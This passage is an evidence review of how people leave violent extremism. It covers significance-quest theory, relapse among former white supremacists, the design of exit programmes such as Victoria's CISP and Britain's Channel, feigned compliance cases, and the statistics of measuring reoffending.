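Some contact with people the movement hates makes matters worse. For some of the white supremacists in the study, the event that first turned them towards extremism involved black people. Others had felt lonely as members of a racial minority in their school or neighbourhood. Brown recommends "optimal contact", which means arranging positive experiences with people the movement hates, and notes that friendship is especially important.

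Contact can also fail if it feels like pressure. Interviewees described failed attempts to help in 19 cases, most often by relatives, and said that punitive police action often made people more extreme. Matthew, a Jewish student, took a gentler approach to Derek Black, then a white nationalist. According to PBS, Matthew thought including Black would give him a better chance of influence than ignoring or confronting Black. Black later left white nationalism, but invitations that change nothing probably get much less attention.

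The RAND study has a similar problem. It recruited interviewees through two organisations that work with former extremists and their families, and let the interviewees choose what to talk about. Twelve of the 20 people who had given up their beliefs were now helping others do the same, and people who do that work have good reason to remember and retell stories of kindness. Since nobody in the sample was still active, we can't tell how often members receive such kindness without changing.

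### Another way to matter

A member who gives up his beliefs may also lose the respect they brought him. One person in the RAND study recalled how great it felt when people crossed the street to avoid him.

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski thinks the desire for respect is central to extremism. *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) defines the quest for significance as the desire for social worth, which means mattering to people whose good opinion one wants. This differs from self-esteem, because a person can think well of himself while everyone around him looks down on him. People usually gain significance by living up to values they share with their group. The desire isn't always active, but rejection, failure, humiliation or a chance of glory can awaken it.

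The desire for significance doesn't lead to violence by itself. A recruit also needs a narrative in which violence for the cause earns respect, and a network of people who accept it and will respect him for acting on it. His loss of significance may have nothing to do with the cause. *Terrorism*, by Kruglanski, Bélanger and colleagues, cites research on Palestinian suicide bombers, including a woman stigmatised for infertility and a boy with HIV.

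According to the theory, a member can move away from violence in two ways. First, his wish for safety, comfort and family may regain its strength. Kruglanski and colleagues argue that a strong commitment to one goal suppresses others, and quote a former member of a Tamil Tiger suicide squad who said that family and relationships "are forgotten in that place". Second, he may find another way to matter, perhaps as a teacher, a father or someone who helps others leave. He can then more easily admit that the cause was wrong. Without another role, admitting this would mean accepting both that he had wasted years of his life and that he no longer mattered.

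The kind of job therefore matters. A bomber whose village admired him may find stacking shelves humiliating, and in Kruglanski's theory humiliation is one of the things that can awaken the desire for significance.

Most of the evidence for the theory is about why people join. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a systematic review, finds some good evidence that loss of significance is quite common among radical offenders. Researchers have also tested whether the theory explains why people leave, in a rehabilitation programme in Sri Lanka. One weakness of the theory is its breadth. Kruglanski and colleagues treat honour, vengeance, humiliation and devotion to a leader as special cases of the same motive, so a researcher could find a quest for significance in almost anyone's life.

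The theory also treats the narrative and the network as separate, though they may go together in practice. Ellenberg (2025), in a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, argues that researchers can't really separate them, because a person's ideology is the narrative his network shares. If she is right, arguing with a member about his ideas may do little good while he still depends on his comrades for respect.

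### Old reactions that return

People who have found a new identity can still react in the old way. Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former white supremacists, including Klan members, neo-Nazis and racist skinheads, in sessions that ran from four to more than eight hours each. All had left and no longer considered themselves white supremacists, and some had been out for more than a decade. Seventy-four said leaving had been substantially difficult. Sixty-two described urges to return to hate or some kind of relapse, and 35 explicitly called hate an addiction.

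Some of these reactions lasted only a moment. Teddy got goose bumps when he saw swastikas in war films, even in scenes where the Germans were being slaughtered. Brent couldn't stop listening to neo-Nazi rock, although he rejected the lyrics and had married an African American woman.

Other reactions led to more serious behaviour. Bonnie, who had left recently, went back to a fast-food restaurant because her order was wrong. She argued with a female employee she thought was Mexican, shouted a racial insult and "White power", and gave a Nazi salute on her way out. She was overcome with shame afterwards. Jackson had left more than 15 years earlier and had since built a new identity around civil rights activism. When he heard that his daughter was seeing someone who was partly Hispanic, he shouted at her about bloodlines until she cried. It took him about half an hour to realise what he had done.

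Simi and colleagues explain these episodes by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Years of music, salutes and fights can make a reaction automatic, so it returns even after a person has deliberately rejected the ideology behind it. Many former members try to talk themselves out of such reactions. Darren, a truck driver, still catches himself assuming that a Mexican driver who cuts him off is in the country illegally. He reminds himself that the man may just be having a bad day.

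Shame may help people change, but it can also leave them with little sense of worth. In *Becoming an Ex-Extremist*, DeMichele, Simi and Blee (2025) interviewed 47 former members of American extremist groups and found that shame, embarrassment and guilt pushed them towards the person they hoped to become and away from the one they feared becoming. But one former extremist, Bonnie, was so ashamed of her past that she didn't consider herself important enough to interview. Simi and colleagues think people like her, who have no other source of self-worth, are at greater risk of such reactions, a view that fits Kruglanski's theory.

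Identity therefore seems to involve habits as well as beliefs, and the habits can last longer. An official would probably be wrong to take Jackson's outburst as proof that he had only pretended to change.

We can infer much less about risk. Simi and colleagues did not measure how many former members committed new offences or rejoined a movement. Their sample included only former members, so it excluded anyone who had gone back for good. Some of the 62 people who described urges or relapses never acted on their urges. Bonnie, for example, said she had wanted to beat the woman up, but she walked out. Nobody knows whether she is more likely to attack someone than a former member who has no such outbursts, or than a bad-tempered person who was never an extremist.

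The comparison with addiction also needs caution. Simi and colleagues did not scan anyone's brain, and they say they are not proposing a new diagnosis. They acknowledge that people may describe their past as an addiction because the idea is familiar and makes them seem less responsible. In the RAND study, people felt drawn back in only six of the 32 cases, often because they missed the thrill or were isolated. Methods from addiction treatment could be useful even if hate isn't really an addiction. Brown recommends trying them, for example by pairing a former member with a "buddy" who can help him avoid a relapse.

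### Four explanations of why belief changes

Members may stop believing because someone persuades them, they get to know people they hated, they find a new identity, or they adjust their beliefs to fit how they now behave. This last change can happen because acting against one's beliefs causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and changing the beliefs can reduce it. Kruglanski and colleagues also note that some researchers think ideology often serves to justify violence after the fact. If so, someone who no longer acts for the movement may need its ideology less.

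The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | When belief should change | Who should change most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | After hearing a convincing objection, before or after exit | People who hear the best arguments | Good arguments rarely change anyone's mind |
| Contact | After good experiences with the hated group | People who make friends in that group | People make such friends but still hate the group as a whole |
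| New identity | As the person gains respect in another role | People with a role they value outside the movement | People without a new role change just as much |
| Changed conduct | Gradually, after the person stops taking part | People who chose to leave, since those forced out can blame the force | People forced out change just as much |

Argument alone looks like the weakest explanation for changes in belief, since interviewees often describe heavy-handed attempts to change them as counterproductive. But some people need new arguments before they can give up old beliefs. Carter had to learn another way to read scripture, and AQ's followers in Bima heard religious reasons for leaving from a man they already trusted. Some exit programmes, including one in Australia, therefore address ideology directly.

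Contact with members of a hated group explains why someone stops hating them better than it explains why he gives up a doctrine. A jihadist who believes God requires him to fight could make a Christian friend and still believe it. Only eight of RAND's 32 cases involved Islamic extremists, so the study offers limited evidence on this.

TM's history fits the idea that beliefs adjust to conduct, because he lost his beliefs during ten years of inactivity. But in that time he could also have heard new arguments, made friends with immigrants, or come to see himself mainly as a father. His beliefs may also have faded because he no longer went to meetings where people repeated them. Horgan and Braddock suggest that Colombian deserters were closer to deradicalization than fighters who demobilised on orders. That would also fit the idea that beliefs adjust to conduct, although the deserters may have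 believed less to begin with.

The case that a new identity changes beliefs is somewhat stronger, since identity change is central to the Phoenix Model and to the work of DeMichele and colleagues. But a new identity may be a result of changed beliefs as well as a cause, because a man who still thinks Jews run the world is unlikely to volunteer for a charity that fights antisemitism.

Repeated interviews that continue after exit could help test explanations for why beliefs change. If beliefs usually weakened before people made new friends or found a new role, contact and identity would seem less important.

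Someone helping a former member can draw on more than one of the explanations. For example, coaching football in a mixed neighbourhood could give a man respect, new friends and a different routine, and someone he trusts could discuss the ideology with him when he is willing to listen.

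## Running an exit programme

According to *Combating the Terrorist Stigma* (Clubb, Altier and colleagues, 2024), governments run more than 36 programmes to rehabilitate and reintegrate people who have committed terrorist offences. Charities run others. Staff must decide whom to accept, what to offer, who should deliver it and when to stop.

The Community Integration Support Program, in the Australian state of Victoria, is one of the better documented exit programmes. It began in 2010 because convicted terrorists were entering the state's prisons, and since 2014 it has also taken people in the community who seem to be moving towards violence. It deals only with Islamist extremism. Victoria Police and the prison service work on it with the Board of Imams Victoria, a Muslim religious body.

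Britain divides this work between two schemes, both part of its Prevent strategy. The Desistance and Disengagement Programme is for people who have been involved in terrorism. Channel is for people at risk of being drawn in, most of whom have never belonged to an extremist movement. Channel is therefore mainly preventive, but its cases go through much the same steps as those in an exit programme, and Britain publishes figures for many of those steps.

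### Referral and assessment

Anyone in Britain can refer a person to Prevent, and schools, hospitals, councils and prisons have a legal duty to consider it. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) describes the next steps. Police check the person against their intelligence records, and an officer then looks for any sign of a problem that Prevent deals with. If the officer finds one and a supervisor agrees, the officer gathers more information and decides whether to send the case to a Channel panel. The local authority chairs the panel, whose members can include police, social workers, teachers and mental health professionals.

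Most Prevent referrals do not lead to support through Channel. The National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* counts 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025. Police judged 78 percent of them ineligible for Channel, usually because they did not think the person was at risk of radicalisation, but sometimes because the risk was too high. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that panels discussed 2,159 cases that year and adopted 1,810, and that 56 percent of the people in adopted cases agreed to support. Roughly one in ten referrals therefore ended with the person agreeing to support.

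An assessor can mistakenly close a dangerous case or pass on a harmless one, and the second mistake is hard to avoid when dangerous people are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 10,000 people referred would go on to attack someone, and that assessors pass on nine of them along with 10 percent of the rest. The panels would receive 1,008 cases, of which 999 would be harmless, and one attacker would still have been turned away. Real assessors may do much worse.

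Axel Rudakubana's school referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, when he was showing an interest in terrorism and some disturbed and violent behaviour. Police managed his case briefly after the first referral, but rejected all three referrals without sending him to a panel. In July 2024, aged 17, he murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport. Anderson, a lawyer who was then the interim commissioner for Prevent, thinks police should at least have gathered more information about him, as one of their assessors had recommended.

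Rudakubana had no clear ideology, and officials still disagree about such cases. In the year to September 2025, 30 percent of referrals involved a clear, dominant extremist ideology, compared with 73 percent in 2017. Anderson recommends that Prevent accept people who are fascinated by extreme violence but have no fixed ideology. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office and the police have not agreed when such people should qualify for Channel. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 86 percent of children's referrals without a clear ideology went no further, compared with 60 percent of those with one. Police handed at least 65 percent of closed cases from schools and colleges back to education, so a teacher who asks for help because the school can't cope with a pupil may get him back.

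Sending more people to panels also has drawbacks. The audit office's full report, *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), warns that panels are discussing more borderline cases and that different areas may decide them inconsistently. Panels often have to decide before other agencies have answered their requests for information. The Home Office left 28 percent of its £23.4 million Prevent budget unspent in 2025–26, so money isn't the only constraint.

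### Voluntary or compulsory

Channel is voluntary, and a parent or guardian must consent for anyone under 18. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), if someone refuses or drops out, other services may offer help while the police manage any risk. Police can also take over a case that becomes too risky for Channel.

In the year to March 2025, people refused to take part in 616 of the 1,383 adopted cases for which Home Office statistics record an answer. If the people who refuse are more dangerous than those who accept, a voluntary scheme will miss the cases that matter most. That is the best argument for compulsion. Courts and probation services can require a released prisoner to attend appointments.

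Nobody can make a participant confide in a mentor, and a man who attends to avoid going back to prison has good reason to say what the mentor wants to hear. Compulsion is more useful for things that don't depend on sincerity, such as keeping him away from old comrades or making sure someone sees him every week.

People join the Victorian programme partly because it offers something they want. For *An Evidence-Informed Theory of Change for Facilitating Disengagement from Violent Extremism*, Spaaij, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people connected with the programme, including 24 current or former clients. Some had joined to learn more about Islam, and one called it a "free education". Others may have wanted parole, since the clients who went to prison had to serve an average of 11 years before they could be considered for it. Someone who joins for a selfish reason can still change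 later, but staff shouldn't infer much from attendance alone.

### Making a plan

Staff in Victoria use the Pro-Integration Model to assess each client in five areas. The areas are ideology, identity, social relations, coping and "action orientation", which roughly means whether he prefers peaceful or violent ways of getting what he needs. Police, prison staff and imams who manage cases take the same two-day training. They learn to identify a client's needs, decide which to deal with first and record a baseline, so they can later tell whether anything has changed.

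The order in which a programme provides help can matter. Suppose a client is about to leave prison with nowhere to live, a wife who won't speak to him and a conviction that democracy is a sin. If he spends his first month sleeping on an old comrade's sofa, weekly talks with a mentor about democracy are unlikely to achieve much. Finding him a room first would give the mentor a better chance of changing his mind.

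The plan may also need clinicians. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports that 36 percent of people referred to Prevent had at least one recorded mental health condition or form of neurodiversity. In Victoria, by contrast, 20 of the 26 clients whose mental health was known had no diagnosed or observable problem before they offended.

Spaaij and colleagues turned their findings into a theory of change, an account of how a programme's activities should lead to its results. In their theory, clients will gradually engage with the programme if trusted and skilled staff give them mentoring, social support and clinical help suited to their culture and needs. They should then build better relationships and a non-violent identity, cope better, and come to reject violence as an answer to grievances. These changes should keep them from terrorism.

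CNA's *Pathways to Change* (2026), an American practitioners' guide to the study, separates early results, such as trust and readiness to change, from later ones, such as a new identity. The distinction is useful to a caseworker. After six months she can reasonably ask whether the client talks to her openly, but it would be too soon to conclude much if he still holds his old views.

The theory is hard to test as it stands. It is based on what clients and staff said had helped, and nobody removed one component to see whether the rest still worked. If a client fails, staff can always say that he didn't trust them enough or that they hadn't tailored the plan closely enough.

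### Theology or practical help

The Victorian programme avoids the word deradicalization, but its imams spend much of their time on religious ideas. They discuss Islamic teaching on violence in Australia with clients, most of whom eventually decide that violence conflicts with their faith. Several clients said they had known little about their religion when they offended. "Our teachers were YouTube," one explained. Another noticed that the imams used some of the same sources as the extremists but explained the context better.

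Sarakibi, Ilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology and Cognitive Complexity in Terrorism*, drew on interviews with 24 people, 20 of them convicted of terrorism-related offences, to explain why reappraising an ideology might help someone leave terrorism. They argue that ideology draws many people into terrorism by reducing their cognitive complexity, the capacity to see an issue from several sides and weigh its context, so that they come to think in abstractions such as believers and enemies. Reappraising the ideology can restore some of that complexity. For example, an imam might take a verse about fighting and ask when it was revealed, who was at war and how jurists have limited its use. A client who has learned to ask these questions can't easily go back to treating the verse as an order.

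The researchers' summary of the work, published by Hindustan Times in September 2026, quotes a participant who had learned "to pay attention to context, that it's not black and white". He had been very judgemental before, and found it difficult to be humbled. Participants kept many of the values that had drawn them to terrorism, including justice and self-sacrifice, but found lawful ways to act on them and extended them to people they had thought unworthy.

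These interviews are good evidence of how participants understand their own change, but weaker evidence that more complex thinking caused it. Some took place years into rehabilitation, and participants whom imams had taught to think about context may simply have been repeating those lessons when they described themselves. They were also growing older, which could explain some of the change. Psychologists can score how complex a person's statements are, so a programme could record clients when they join and again each year, and check whether their scores rise before their behaviour changes.

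Some of the researchers were also close to the programme. Sheikh Moustapha Sarakibi, who co-wrote both studies, belongs to the Board of Imams Victoria, and the paper on ideology combines practitioners' experience with academic research. His co-authors on the theory of change study were at Victoria University. Victoria Police commissioned and paid for that study. The police and the board arranged access, though Spaaij and colleagues report that neither played a role in conducting the research. Insiders can notice things outsiders would miss, and clients may speak more freely to them, but insiders also have more reason to think that religious mentoring works.

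Theology can take up only a small part of a client's week. A police representative pointed out that someone might spend two hours with a mentor and then 22 in a chaotic or stressful home. The programme therefore employs clinicians, a family support officer and a reintegration officer as well as imams. Some clients saw a mental health clinician often, some needed help to make peace with their families, and others wanted a degree. One client thought that no single thing had changed him, "just everything, all the support I had".

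Changing someone's beliefs can create new problems. In the yearly assessments, clients improved most in ideology and social relations and least in coping. By the fourth year, more clients had got worse at coping than had improved. Spaaij and colleagues suggest that clients had to find other ways to meet some of the needs the movement had met, and that some prisoners struggled with serving a long sentence for a cause they had given up. A programme that argued a client out of his beliefs and then closed his case would leave him to deal with these problems alone. Jensen and colleagues found that, among American far-right extremists, former prisoners who were disillusioned also needed better work, education or treatment to leave.

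### Who should do the work

The Exit programmes in Scandinavia and Germany began as a way to help people leave the far right. Norway's started in 1997, drawing on Tore Bjørgo's research, and relied heavily on parents and on the teachers, police and social workers who already knew the young people. Kent Lindahl, a former neo-Nazi, helped start Exit in Sweden in 1998, and the programme became known for employing former members of the far right as coaches. Bernd Wagner, a former police detective, and Ingo Hasselbach, a former neo-Nazi leader, founded EXIT-Deutschland in 2000. It is independent of the state and mostly waits for people who want to leave to get in touch. Germany's domestic intelligence service opened its own exit programme in 2001.

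A charity has an advantage over police and intelligence services with a member who fears arrest. He may need help with problems he won't discuss with an officer, such as how he earned his money or who sold him a gun. But a charity can't protect him from armed former comrades, and it knows only what he discloses, while police may know that he met one of those comrades last night. Police also meet people who would never volunteer, whereas a programme that waits for a phone call starts with people who already have doubts.

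Victoria tries to get the benefits of both. Police employ the case managers and hold the assessments, while the imams build the relationship. One client said that if the government did the work itself "there would be no trust". Even so, clients are often suspicious of the imams, and some said they spent months, or even the first year, testing whether their mentor was sincere. Any such partnership needs a clear rule about what a mentor passes on to the police, and the client should know it before he starts to talk, because if he finds out afterwards he may well stop talking to everyone.

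The choice between former members and professionals depends partly on the movement. A former neo-Nazi knows what it is like to lose all his friends at once, and he has shown that leaving is possible. However, earlier reviews found no study that had clearly measured how effective former members are, and Simi and colleagues' work suggests that some still struggle with old reactions. Former members need supervision and can't replace a psychologist. The Victorian imams get their authority from their learning, and one had studied in Saudi Arabia for eight years. Clients told Spaaij and colleagues that this learning mattered. Clients also valued warmth, for example in a mentor who laughed and wasn't judgemental. White supremacists have no equally respected scholars who could tell them they have misread the texts, which may be one reason Exit programmes have relied more on former members.

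### Monitoring and feigned compliance

Every year, a panel from several agencies scores the Victorian clients in the five areas. Spaaij and colleagues compared the later scores of 35 clients, 34 of them men, with each client's first-year scores. They counted a client as mostly better if the client had improved by any amount in at least three areas.

| Compared with the first year | Clients | Mostly better | Mostly unchanged | Mostly worse | Mixed |
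|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second year | 26 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Third year | 21 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth year | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

They conclude that most clients do not improve substantially until they have spent at least three years in the programme. If so, a scheme that funds six months of mentoring will usually be too short to work.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The 26 clients in the first row include five who had only two years of data, and the published totals don't show how many of those five had improved. Among the other 21, the number who were better could have risen from anywhere between five and ten in the second year to 11 in the third, so the extra year may have made almost no difference. The panel also includes people from the programme, who know how long each client has attended. With no comparison group, the scores can't show what would have happened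 without the programme. They do show that progress can reverse, because a quarter of the clients with four years of data were mostly worse than when they started.

Scores also depend on what clients choose to reveal. Ali Harbi Ali's school in south London referred him to Prevent in 2014. Anderson found that the first steps went well, with a Channel panel adopting the case and arranging for a mentor to discuss ideology with him. Harbi Ali hid his true beliefs at their first meeting, and none of the further meetings that police had commissioned took place. In 2021 he murdered the MP David Amess. More meetings might have exposed the pretence, but Anderson cautions that they might not have, and that even a well-run case might not have prevented a murder several years later.

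Usman Khan fooled people for longer. He had been imprisoned for a terrorist offence and took part in rehabilitation work in prison and after his release in 2018. In November 2019 he went to a prisoner education event at Fishmongers' Hall in London, where he had been welcomed as a success story, and killed Jack Merritt and Saskia Jones. The jury at the inquests into their deaths found serious failings in how the authorities had managed him, including a blind spot about the risk he posed, caused by his image as a "poster boy" for the education scheme. The jury also criticised the lack of a psychological assessment after he left prison.

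Good behaviour in a session is weak evidence because both sincere clients and clever pretenders will show it. Staff can learn more from whether the client behaves the same way with people who have no say over his freedom, such as whether he still avoids his old comrades when he thinks nobody will report it, and whether his sister describes the same man as his mentor does. A client who admits to doubts and bad weeks may also be more credible than one who has an approved answer to everything, at least until clients learn that staff think so and start faking doubts. A panel of several agencies can help, but only if each agency knows the client independently, because if they all rely on the mentor's report, he only has to deceive the mentor.

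Staff can also deceive themselves about a client's progress. A mentor who has spent three years on a case wants it to succeed, and a charity that needs funding wants a client to speak at its conference. It would help to have someone who has never met the client review his file, and to not have clients speak at events while staff are still assessing them.

### Closing the case

A programme can't keep every client indefinitely, because staff time is limited. In 2024–25, officials had no further counterterrorism concerns about 58 percent of the people who left Channel. Repeat referrals to Prevent have fallen from 34 to 21 percent over the past decade. These figures are based on officials' judgements and referral counts, so they can't establish whether programmes reduce reoffending.

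Harbi Ali's mentoring lapsed because of poor communication and a lack of follow-up. Such lapses are easier to prevent than deception. A programme can require someone to record the reason for each missed meeting, and can keep a case open until a named person has explained what changed since the first assessment.

The Victorian programme lets clients stay for as long as they would benefit. Its staff follow them from prison into the community, and may introduce a released client to his local imam or mosque. This matters because some congregations shun former prisoners for fear of attracting suspicion. Former clients can return, and the board tries to keep in touch with them as ordinary members of the Muslim community. Ordinary offenders are most likely to reoffend in the first year or two after release, but Spaaij and colleagues doubt that the same timetable applies to terrorism, where a war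 or other political event could matter as much as the time since release. This is a reason to make it easy for clients to return even years later.

Neighbours can undo much of this work by shunning the client. Clubb and colleagues tested whether news of his rehabilitation would change their minds. In April 2021 they asked 1,800 people in Britain to imagine a neighbour on probation after a full prison sentence for incitement to terrorism. Half also read that prison service experts said he had successfully completed a rehabilitation programme. Everyone then rated how likely they were to do four things, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

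| Action | Average without the news | Average with the news |
|---|---|---|
| Invite him to local social activities | 3.29 | 3.63 |
| Try to avoid him | 4.51 | 4.16 |
| Give advice if he asked about finding a job or course | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Warn others about him | 4.07 | 3.94 |

The news made people more willing to invite him and less inclined to avoid him. The effects on giving advice and warning others were too small to distinguish confidently from chance. Ethnocentric respondents, who saw little value in other cultures, were more hostile to the neighbour overall, but the news changed their responses on inviting and avoiding him about as much as other people's.

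A third of a point on a seven-point scale is a modest change, and the average respondent was still slightly unlikely to invite him. Respondents were also saying how they would treat an imaginary man convicted of a fairly minor terrorist offence. They might be less generous to a real offender, or to someone who had planned a bombing.

This finding is hard for officials to apply because everybody in the experiment already knew about the conviction. A real neighbour may not, and telling her that the man next door has completed a terrorist rehabilitation programme would also reveal his past. Telling people makes most sense when that past is already public, or when an employer or landlord has to know about it anyway.

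## Testing whether a programme works

Few people convicted of terrorism reoffend after release, so a programme can have a low reoffending rate without having helped anyone. *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) followed 354 people released in the United States after convictions for terrorism-related offences since September 2001. By June 2020, 11 of them (3.1 percent) had committed a new crime of any kind. Many released extremists never go through a deradicalization programme, so a 3 percent reoffending rate among similar people who did would not show that the programme worked.

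The rate is much lower than that of ordinary American offenders, 68 percent of whom were rearrested within three years in one Justice Department sample, but the two groups differ in ways unrelated to rehabilitation. Only 32 of the 629 people in Hodwitz's full database had a previous conviction, and more than a third had committed non-violent financial offences, such as fraudulent fundraising. Courts also sentenced 78 percent of them to supervised release, for nearly eight years on average. Even without a rehabilitation programme, a 45-year-old who once sent money to Hezbollah and now sees a probation officer every month would be less likely to reoffend than a young burglar.

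Hodwitz considers three explanations for the low rate. Released extremists may hide new offences well, wait longer before committing them, or be less inclined to reoffend. Her database can't detect hidden offences, but she could check whether people were waiting longer by updating her figures. In 2018, four of 247 released people had reoffended, or 1.6 percent. The rate then roughly doubled over the next two years, but she still considers it low enough to suggest that extremists are less inclined to reoffend. With so few cases, the increase could also be due to chance.

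### Who is counted, for how long and for what

Programmes often choose the people least likely to reoffend. *Review of Evidence* (Basra, 2022) examined 34 studies of prison programmes for violent extremists and found that the programmes with the best results kept low-level members apart from committed ideologues and experienced terrorists. The Mishal centre in Pakistan's Swat Valley excluded any Taliban member with "blood on their hands". It reports that 1 percent of the 1,478 people it released between 2010 and 2015 reoffended, but nobody has independently checked this figure.

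Selection can also happen at the end of a programme. Saudi authorities said that about 3,000 prisoners had gone through at least part of their programme in its first five years, and that about 1,400 had renounced their beliefs and been released. They also said that only 1 or 2 percent of those released had been rearrested for security offences. Even if these figures are accurate, the rearrest rate leaves out the 1,600 or so prisoners who were not released, and they may have been the most dangerous.

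A short follow-up can make a programme look better than it is. American forces in Iraq released 43,319 detainees between 2004 and 2007 and detained 3,145 of them again, about 7 percent. Major General Douglas Stone, who took over the camps in 2007, introduced screening, job training, family visits and talks with clerics. Stone's own evaluation reported that, of the 8,546 detainees released between September 2007 and May 2008, American forces detained only 28 again, or 0.3 percent. But if the second count stopped in May 2008, nobody in it had been free for more than about nine months, while some of the first group had been free for years. The insurgency was also changing, and American forces were moving away from mass detention, so they were less likely to detain a released man again whatever he did.

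Silke and Morrison (2020), in *Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners*, also point out that some studies count only new prison sentences as reoffending, while others count a missed appointment with a parole officer. The rates below come from their review, except for Hodwitz's own figure in the first row.

| Released prisoners | Number | Period | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all ideologies | 354 | 2001 to June 2020 | Any new offence | 3.1% |
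| United States, Islamist extremists | 31 | 1990 to May 2019 | Reoffending | 13% |
| England and Wales | 196 | 2013 to 2019 | Conviction for another terrorism-related offence | 3% |
| Netherlands, under specialist probation | 189 | 2012 to 2018 | Any new offence | 5.8% (4.2% terrorism-related) |
| Belgium, jihadists | 557 | 1990 to 2019 | Reoffending | 2.3% (4.8% with suspected re-engagement) |
| Northern Ireland, paramilitaries | 453 | 1998 to 2011 | Recall to custody | 5% (2.2% terrorism-related) |
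| Guantanamo Bay | 714 | 2002 to January 2017 | Confirmed re-engagement | 16.9% (29.1% with suspected re-engagement) |
| Israel, "security prisoners" | 1,517 | Held between 2004 and 2017 | Reoffending within five years | 60.2% |

The British government's rate excludes two released prisoners who had attacked people in London before it was published. Police shot Usman Khan dead during his attack in November 2019, so he was never convicted of it. Sudesh Amman attacked in February 2020, ten days after leaving prison, when the counting period had already ended. Including Khan would raise the rate to 3.6 percent.

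Basra considers re-engagement a more realistic measure than reconviction because it includes people who return to a movement without a court finding out. But it can rest on much weaker evidence. American officials could list a former Guantanamo detainee as suspected of re-engaging based on a single source. An independent review in 2014 used stricter criteria and found only 54 confirmed or suspected cases among 640 released detainees, or 8.4 percent. Even recalls to custody are open to interpretation. In Northern Ireland, the count that Horgan and Braddock cite has 16 people re-arrested for terrorist-related activity, while Silke and Morrison's, which runs to 2011, has only ten recalled for it.

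Israel is the main exception. Its security prisoners reoffended more often than its ordinary prisoners, whose rate was 41.3 percent. But the security prisoners had served only 32 weeks on average, some less than a week, and not all had been convicted. Silke and Morrison suspect that many were rioters or street protesters. The state of the conflict may also matter, since the fighting had largely ended in Northern Ireland and Sri Lanka, where few released prisoners reoffended.

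Some evidence suggests that a short follow-up period captures most reoffending. In Belgium, only three of the 13 reoffenders committed their new offence more than nine months after release. However, the study ended in 2019, so prisoners released in 2018 had little time to be counted as late reoffenders.

The rate of return is far higher in the 87 terrorist memoirs that Altier and her colleagues used to study why people leave. *Returning to the Fight*, by Altier, Boyle and Horgan, found that the memoirists went back about as often as ordinary criminals reoffend, except after a whole group had chosen to disarm. Sageman (2021), in *On Recidivism*, gives their rate as 64.6 percent and objects that the sample is unrepresentative. He also accuses the researchers of confusing the share of returners in a sample with a base rate, the share among everyone who leaves.

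Memoirs can give a misleading picture of how many former terrorists return to terrorism. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 former terrorists go back, and that 40 percent of those 50 write a memoir, because they have had more eventful lives, compared with 2 percent of the others. There would be 20 memoirs by people who went back and 19 by people who didn't. Someone who read them all might conclude that half of all former terrorists return, when only 5 percent do.

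Comparisons between the memoir authors are more useful than the overall rate. Authors were less likely to return as they got older, and more likely to if they held radical beliefs or had ties to people involved in terrorism. Once the researchers took beliefs and ties into account, marriage, children and jobs did not usually protect against a return, at least in the short term. These comparisons are some of the best evidence that people who keep their beliefs are more likely to go back. However, authors who went back may be more inclined to say they never stopped believing.

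### How many people a test needs

A small programme can't learn much even from a perfect record. Suppose that it has 30 graduates and none has reoffended. If each of them had a 10 percent chance of reoffending, independently of the others, the probability that all 30 would stay out of trouble is:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

A programme with 30 graduates and a true rate of 10 percent would therefore have a perfect record about 4 percent of the time. At a true rate of 9.5 percent, it would have one 5 percent of the time, the usual cut-off, so staff can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 9.5 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of graduates, which gives 10 percent for 30 people and 1 percent for 300.

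If the programme had no effect and each of its 30 graduates had a 3.1 percent chance of reoffending, the rate Hodwitz found, there would be a 39 percent chance that none of them would reoffend.

To find out whether a programme reduces reoffending, researchers need a similar group of people who didn't take part. Suppose that 5 percent reoffend without the programme and 2.5 percent with it, which would be an impressive result. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that does exist, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

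n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference the researchers hope to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, detecting small differences requires very large groups.

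Even with 900 people in each group, researchers would expect only 45 reoffenders in one and 22 or 23 in the other. With 100 in each, they would expect five in one and two or three in the other, a difference that often occurs by chance.

The two groups together would need about 1,800 people. About 17 of the people in Hodwitz's database leave American prisons each year, so a trial that relied on them would take more than a century to recruit enough people. Countries could pool their prisoners, but they would have to agree on the programme and on what counts as reoffending.

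### What the systematic reviews found

A systematic review searches for every study on a question, using rules set in advance. Two such reviews for the Campbell Collaboration, an international research network, looked for evidence that programmes work.

In *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on programmes that assess each client, plan support to suit that person and follow the case until it closes. They searched journals, research repositories and reports from outside academic publishing for work from 2000 to 2022 in seven languages, followed up citations and consulted experts. They found no study that met their standard for evidence of effectiveness, which required an experiment or a strong quasi-experiment, where researchers compare similar groups without having assigned people to them at random.

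Lewis and colleagues found 47 studies of how such programmes operate. Cooperation between agencies, trained staff and enough money helped programmes run well, while political pressure and too much emphasis on risk hindered them. Eleven of the studies considered whether participation should be compulsory, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that the benefits of compulsory and voluntary participation remain unclear. Practitioners seemed to prefer voluntary programmes but had trouble with people who didn't want to join. A government can't use these findings to judge whether a well-run programme prevents more violence than a badly run one, or than no programme.

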